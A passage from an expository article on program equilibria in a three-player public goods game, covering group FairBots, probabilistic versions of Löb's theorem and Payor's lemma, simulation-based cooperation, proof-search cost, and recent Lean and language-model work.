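With three players, a single conditional cooperator in the group can make exploiting JustBot unprofitable. Suppose player 3 submits a group JustBot, which contributes if it finds a proof that the others would contribute if a group FairBot took its place. Player 2 submits a group FairBot, and player 1 submits a program that contributes only if it finds a group FairBot's text in player 3's position. Player 1's program keeps its unit while the JustBot contributes. Player 2's FairBot has no proof that player 1's program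 contributes, so it keeps its unit too. Player 1 earns 5/3, but would have earned 2 by submitting a group FairBot.

The WaitFairBots are a third obstacle to optimality, since any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with some of them. LaVictoire and his co-authors still consider PrudentBot good enough for the modal agents one might expect to meet. They think programs like TrollBot and JustBot are unlikely to arise naturally, but have no formal way to exclude them.

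They also leave open whether a weaker definition of optimality could work. One suggestion is to let programs reason about *all* possible opponents, so that a program could, for instance, require proof that its partner is unexploitable. According to a closing comment on *Modal combat*, however, the evidence points away from any deeply useful form of optimality for these programs.

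## Doubtful members and the cost of proof

Group FairBot acts only on proof, and the results so far assume that it has enough time to search for one. In practice, members often have good evidence about one another but no proof, and a search can take longer than anyone is willing to wait.

### Why Löb's theorem fails for probable belief

Suppose the members assign probabilities to sentences, including sentences about their own probabilities. Choose a threshold c, such as 0.9, and let B(X) be the sentence "the probability of X is above c". A probabilistic group FairBot would contribute if and only if B(all the others contribute) is true. To repeat the group proof, we would need Löb's theorem with B in place of □.

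In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Demski explains why the theorem fails under this change. People can be confident that their belief about X is accurate and still consider X unlikely. For example, a weather forecaster may put the chance of snow tomorrow at 1%. She also accepts "if I put the chance of snow above 90%, it will snow", if only because she knows she doesn't put it above 90%. Löb's axiom, with B in place of □, would then require her to expect snow. This situation cannot arise in PA, because PA cannot prove that X has no proof.

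The eleven-step proof of Löb's theorem fails where it uses distributivity. Demski calculated the loss in a March 2023 post, *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*. If X → Y and X each have probability above c, it follows only that Y has probability above 2c − 1. With c = 0.9, the proof yields a probability above 0.8 for E, "everyone cooperates", but the members require 0.9.

The gap would close if the members were always certain of their own probabilities, but a consistent theory can't prove that they are. Suppose a theory could, and let L be the sentence "the probability of L is at most c". If L had a probability above c, the members would be certain of this and hence certain that L is false, so L would have probability 0. The probability of L is therefore at most c. But that is L, so the theory proves L and must give it probability 1, a contradiction.

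Without Löb's theorem, universal defection becomes possible again. For group FairBots that search for proofs in PA, "everyone defects" was not a solution because PA cannot prove that a search fails. But a theory that gives refutable sentences probability 0 can prove that 0 = 1 is improbable. It therefore proves the members' equations when 0 = 1 replaces every aᵢ, and also when 0 = 0 does. Universal cooperation and universal defection both fit the rule, so the rule does not determine which one occurs.

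### Payor's lemma with probabilities

Demski's 2023 post shows that Payor's lemma needs much less than Löb's theorem. It assumes two rules:

If the theory proves X, it proves that X has probability 1.

If the theory proves X → Y, it proves that the probability of X is at most that of Y.

The first rule gives necessitation for B. The second gives a property Demski calls weak distributivity, which means that if the theory *proves* X → Y, it also proves B(X) → B(Y). The proof of Payor's lemma applies distributivity only to the tautology X → (□X → X), so the weak form is enough and no probability is lost. Therefore, if the theory proves B(B(X) → X) → X, it proves X.

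Applied to a group, the rule is

aᵢ ↔ B(B(E) → E).

A member contributes when it is confident that the group would cooperate if cooperation were probable. The lemma then gives a proof of E, which is stronger than showing that E is highly probable.

Demski introduced the result with the words "too good to be true? Please check my math." The two rules alone allow a theory to give every sentence probability 1, even contradictions. Demski therefore proposed two more rules, that refutable sentences have probability 0 and that the probabilities of X and Y have the same sum as those of X ∧ Y and X ∨ Y. Demski left open whether the four rules are consistent, since self-referential sentences like L could make them inconsistent, but conjectured that some version of the lemma holds in many theories of self-referential probability.

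In November 2023 Yudhister Kumar tried to supply such a theory in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*. Kumar used a logic that Paul Christiano and others had developed in 2012 and shown to be consistent. In Kumar's three-member version, each member has its own threshold, and the sentence B(E) inside the rule uses the highest of the three. All three cooperate, and Kumar says the argument extends to any number of members.

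The attempt has a gap because Kumar derives both of Demski's rules from the assumption that a sentence has probability 1 exactly when the theory proves it. Demski replied in a comment that this assumption is false in Christiano's logic, where the sentence "this sentence has a probability below 1" has probability 1 but is neither true nor provable. Kumar later added a note in which he called the post's framing "somewhat confused" and asked readers not to take it literally, but stood by some of its core intuitions. The proof also distinguishes members only by their thresholds, so it covers only members who agree about the probabilities, although the post gives each member its own probabilities.

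Even if the lemma holds, the rule doesn't protect members from a DefectBot. Suppose member 3 is a DefectBot. The theory refutes E, so it gives E probability 0 and proves that B(E) is false. It therefore proves the conditional B(E) → E. By the first rule the conditional has probability 1, so members 1 and 2 contribute. They get 4/3 each and the DefectBot gets 7/3. Christiano's logic gives the same result, because a member that assigns E probability 0 also assigns probability 1 to the claim that E's probability is below the threshold. This example contradicts Kumar's description of the strategy as "I will only cooperate if there are no defectors".

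| A member contributes if it gives a probability above c to | Three such members | Two such members and a DefectBot |
|---|---|---|
| "All the others contribute" | Universal cooperation and universal defection both fit the rule | Both keep their units |
| "If E has a probability above c, then E" | All contribute | Both contribute, and the DefectBot free-rides |

With proofs in PA, the corresponding rules are equivalent by Löb's theorem, so a group can have both guaranteed cooperation and protection from defectors, whereas with probabilities each rule provides only one of them. In 2025 Demski still considered Payor's lemma much better suited to probabilities than Löb's theorem, but was not yet sure how to turn it into a decision procedure.

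### How small doubts add up

Proofs that each member will cooperate combine into one proof that all of them will. High probabilities don't combine this way, because a member can be confident about each of the others separately and still doubt that all of them will cooperate.

Suppose each of the others contributes with probability 0.99. The probability that all of them do depends on how their failures are related:

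| Number of other members | Failures never coincide | Failures are independent | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.99 |

If failures are independent and the threshold is 0.9, a member keeps its unit when there are eleven or more others. All the members reason the same way, so they all keep their units, even though none had seemed likely to defect.

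Critch and colleagues describe a different rule that avoids this collapse. Their version of DUPOC, the two-player FairBot with a limited search, cooperates with probability q if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. When two such programs with large proof bounds play each other, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent.

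The argument carries over to n members if each looks for a proof that every other member contributes with probability at least q. A proof that all n members contribute with at least this probability would make them all do so, which is the premise of Löb's theorem. The probability that everyone contributes is then at least 1 − n(1 − q). For three members, this bound is positive only if q is above 2/3. A commenter on Kumar's post found the same figure for unreliable members under the probabilistic Payor rule.

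In the public goods game, the expected number of contributions matters more than the probability that everyone contributes. If every member contributes with probability q, each member's expected payoff is 1 + q. With q = 0.99 this is 1.99, even in a group of a hundred whose members seldom or never all contribute.

These programs have proved one another's exact probabilities, so the randomness is in what the members do. Members that are unsure what a program does still need a probabilistic substitute for Löb's theorem. Demski also points out, in reply to the commenter, that a conclusion of the form "E has a probability above w" is less closely tied to actual cooperation than a proof of E. It gives a reason to expect cooperation only if the members' probability estimates are good.

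### What reading and proving would cost

LaVictoire and his co-authors ask whether their results imply that sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answer "no, not yet". They call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of the model, and also mention the intractably long computations that even programs with limited searches might need. They think their theorems show that this kind of decision-making is possible, but do not claim that it is practical.

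If a program checks every string in turn, its running time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Even with a two-symbol alphabet, there are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 characters.

Members also need a reliable way to exchange code, because a group FairBot's proof applies only to the code it received. If member 3 submits one program and runs another, members 1 and 2 may contribute based on a valid proof about a program that isn't playing.

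In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld asks what programs one can prove things about in practice. Filan replies that the research seems meant to model agents with good beliefs about each other, which may or may not be proofs, in the hope that something like Löb's theorem still holds. Oesterheld also sees it this way, as partly a metaphor. This reading makes the problem with probabilities more serious, because it relies on an extension to probabilistic beliefs that fails for Löb's theorem and is unfinished for Payor's lemma.

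The interview also describes what people do when computation is scarce. Filan took part in a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on the prediction market Manifold, where entrants submitted short JavaScript programs that were disqualified if they ran too long. Many of the programs searched the opponent's code for a string that meant "I will cooperate with you". Such checks take little computation but are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an earlier tournament in which he thinks the winner contained the words that others looked for and defected anyway.

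### Running the other programs instead

Oesterheld's 2019 alternative is a two-player program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, each simulation usually starts another, but the chain ends with probability 1, after about 1/ε simulations on average. The method doesn't require understanding the opponent's code, so it also works for large neural networks.

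Filan finds the repeated simulation wasteful because a smaller ε makes the chain longer, while the Löbian proof has a fixed length. Oesterheld agrees and suggests that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern, draw the length of the chain at random and skip the simulations.

When each of three programs simulates the other two, the simulations multiply as described at the start. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that for ε below one half, the probability that the programs ever finish is at most ε/(1 − ε). For ε = 0.1, this bound is one in nine.

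One way round this is to run only one of the other two programs, chosen at random, and copy it. The paper shows that this sustains cooperation in a three-player dilemma similar to the public goods game. Suppose player 1 keeps its unit with probability q. Let p be the probability that each of the other two keeps theirs. Each runs player 1's program with probability (1 − ε)/2 and the third player's program with the same probability, so

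p = q(1 − ε)/2 + p(1 − ε)/2,

which gives p = q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε). In the public goods game, player 1 gains q/3 by keeping its unit and loses 4p/3 because the others respond. Keeping therefore doesn't pay if ε is at most 3/5.

This protection is weaker than group FairBot's. With ε = 0.1, each of the two simulating programs contributes 18% of the time when grouped with a DefectBot. The DefectBot gets 1.24 on average, which is less than the 2 it would get by contributing but more than the 1 it gets with group FairBots.

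Simulating one player at random works here because a player who keeps a unit hurts everyone, so the punisher needn't know who defected first. The paper gives another game in which the punisher does need to know. Player 1 can punish player 2 only by taking 3 units from player 2 and giving them to player 3, and can punish player 3 only by doing the reverse. If player 1 runs player 2's program and sees it defect, player 2 may only have been responding to a defection by player 3.

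Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solve the problem by making all the simulations end together. Each program receives a list of random numbers and stops as soon as it reaches one below ε. Before that, it runs all the programs, including its own, on the same list with one or more of the first numbers removed. Every simulation has the same stopping point, so the process ends however many players there are. If programs store and reuse results, the expected running time is polynomial in 1/ε. Without this reuse, it is infinite when at least two of the programs have an ε below one half.

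If all players receive the same list of random numbers, these programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the others could limit them to. With private lists, this result fails for some games, but it holds whenever each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action. The public goods game meets this condition, so everyone can contribute in equilibrium even with private lists.

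The new method requires more coordination than the 2019 program. Filan worries that everyone has to use the same scheme for stopping, and Oesterheld accepts this as a drawback. He adds that programs with slightly different values of ε still finish, but their behavior is harder to predict.

Programs that simulate can also join a group of FairBots. Suppose members 1 and 2 are group FairBots, and member 3 contributes outright with probability ε and otherwise runs one of them at random and copies its move. If members 1 and 2 both contribute, member 3 is certain to contribute too. Let E be the statement that all three contribute. A proof of E would make members 1 and 2 contribute, and therefore member 3. So PA proves □E → E, and by Löb's theorem all three contribute.

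### Trying the right proof first

Critch and colleagues dispute the view that simulation takes less computation than proof search. Their theorems hold regardless of the order in which a program examines possible proofs. If two DUPOCs each start with the proof that they cooperate, both finish in a fraction of a second. More generally, they recommend starting with hypotheses that would close the loop of reasoning about reasoning, such as "we both cooperate", and using the heuristics of existing proof assistants to find the details.

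This is a good answer to the objection that finding a proof takes exponential time, but it leaves the designers to find the proof, or a method that finds it quickly, for programs that other people may have written differently. Critch and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between speed and the freedom to write programs in different ways. A group has the advantage that a single proof of E serves every member. Each member can check the proof for itself, so whoever supplies it doesn't have to be trustworthy.

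A good search order speeds up only the searches that succeed. If one member is a DefectBot, no proof exists, and the others would examine every string before defecting. Their designers can set a time limit, but this, like a small proof bound, can stop a group from cooperating even when a proof exists.

### Institutions and AI systems

A company can read another's bylaws, and inspectors can examine its policies, culture and staff. Critch and colleagues imagine two institutions that will each cooperate once they know that the other will. After inspecting each other, both sign a "cooperative affidavit", whose argument runs roughly as follows:

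1. This document and the attached inspection records are a self-fulfilling prediction that both institutions will cooperate.
2. Members of both can read it and can therefore tell that the other institution will cooperate.
3. Each institution's policies make it cooperate once it has reached that conclusion.
4. Both institutions will therefore cooperate.

The affidavit isn't a contract and adds no means of enforcement. Its argument is circular, but Löb's theorem shows that some circular arguments of this kind are valid. The analogy is incomplete because the theorem's proof uses the auxiliary sentence S, while the affidavit refers directly to itself. Critch and colleagues conjecture that a proof can also refer directly to itself, and list this as an open problem.

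They also argue that the reasoning needn't consist of formal proofs. An agent needs a language that can express numbers and computable functions, a process for deriving beliefs from other beliefs, and a way to represent those derivations and their costs. They regard these as features of general intelligence, so they expect the results to be relevant to highly general AI systems. The difficulty with probabilities is a reason for caution, since an agent can have all three abilities and still be less than certain of its beliefs.

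Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that uses an AI system to decide its donations and publishes the system's code. He sees governments as partly transparent too, because they have constitutions and announce policies such as refusing to negotiate with terrorists. LaVictoire and his co-authors think governments and corporations may resemble the programs they study more closely than individual people do, but wouldn't consider it straightforward to apply their results to either.

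Players may also have reasons to hide their code. Trading firms already let algorithms compete, but Oesterheld notes that revealing a program is unattractive when one side's gain is the other's loss. In practice, he expects players to see only part of each other's code. Partial access could help, because full access makes many bad equilibria possible as well as good ones.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

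Recent work has made the proofs easier to produce and check. Duclaux and colleagues write that deriving outcomes by hand is laborious and error-prone, and more so as programs and games become more complex. Their work in Lean is, to their knowledge, the first computer-checked treatment of programs with limited proof searches, and it also covers programs that are only partly visible to each other. According to Levine, it includes an automated pipeline that writes the proofs of cooperation. The pipeline works on pairs of programs, and the table of outcomes has one theorem per pair, so the work does not yet cover groups of three or more.

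Other researchers replace proof with the judgement of a language model. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write each agent's strategy as readable source code. A language model reads the other agents' code and repeatedly revises its own agent's program to respond better, using game scores and tests of whether the program runs. The method is defined for any number of agents, and they report success in several small coordination games and a grid world where agents gather food together. They credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, who presented related work at NeurIPS 2025, with first using language models as approximate interpreters of other players' code.

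Lin and colleagues motivate this approach by pointing out that no algorithm can verify the behaviour of every possible program. But a group FairBot only needs proofs about the programs in its own group, whose designers may have written them to be easy to verify. The language model can handle messier code, but it can misread a program, so it can't give a proof's guarantee against exploitation. Each rewrite also treats the other agents' code as fixed. In the public goods game, the best response is to contribute if the other two agents are group FairBots, but to keep the unit if they are CooperateBots, so whether repeated rewriting ends in cooperation depends on the starting programs.
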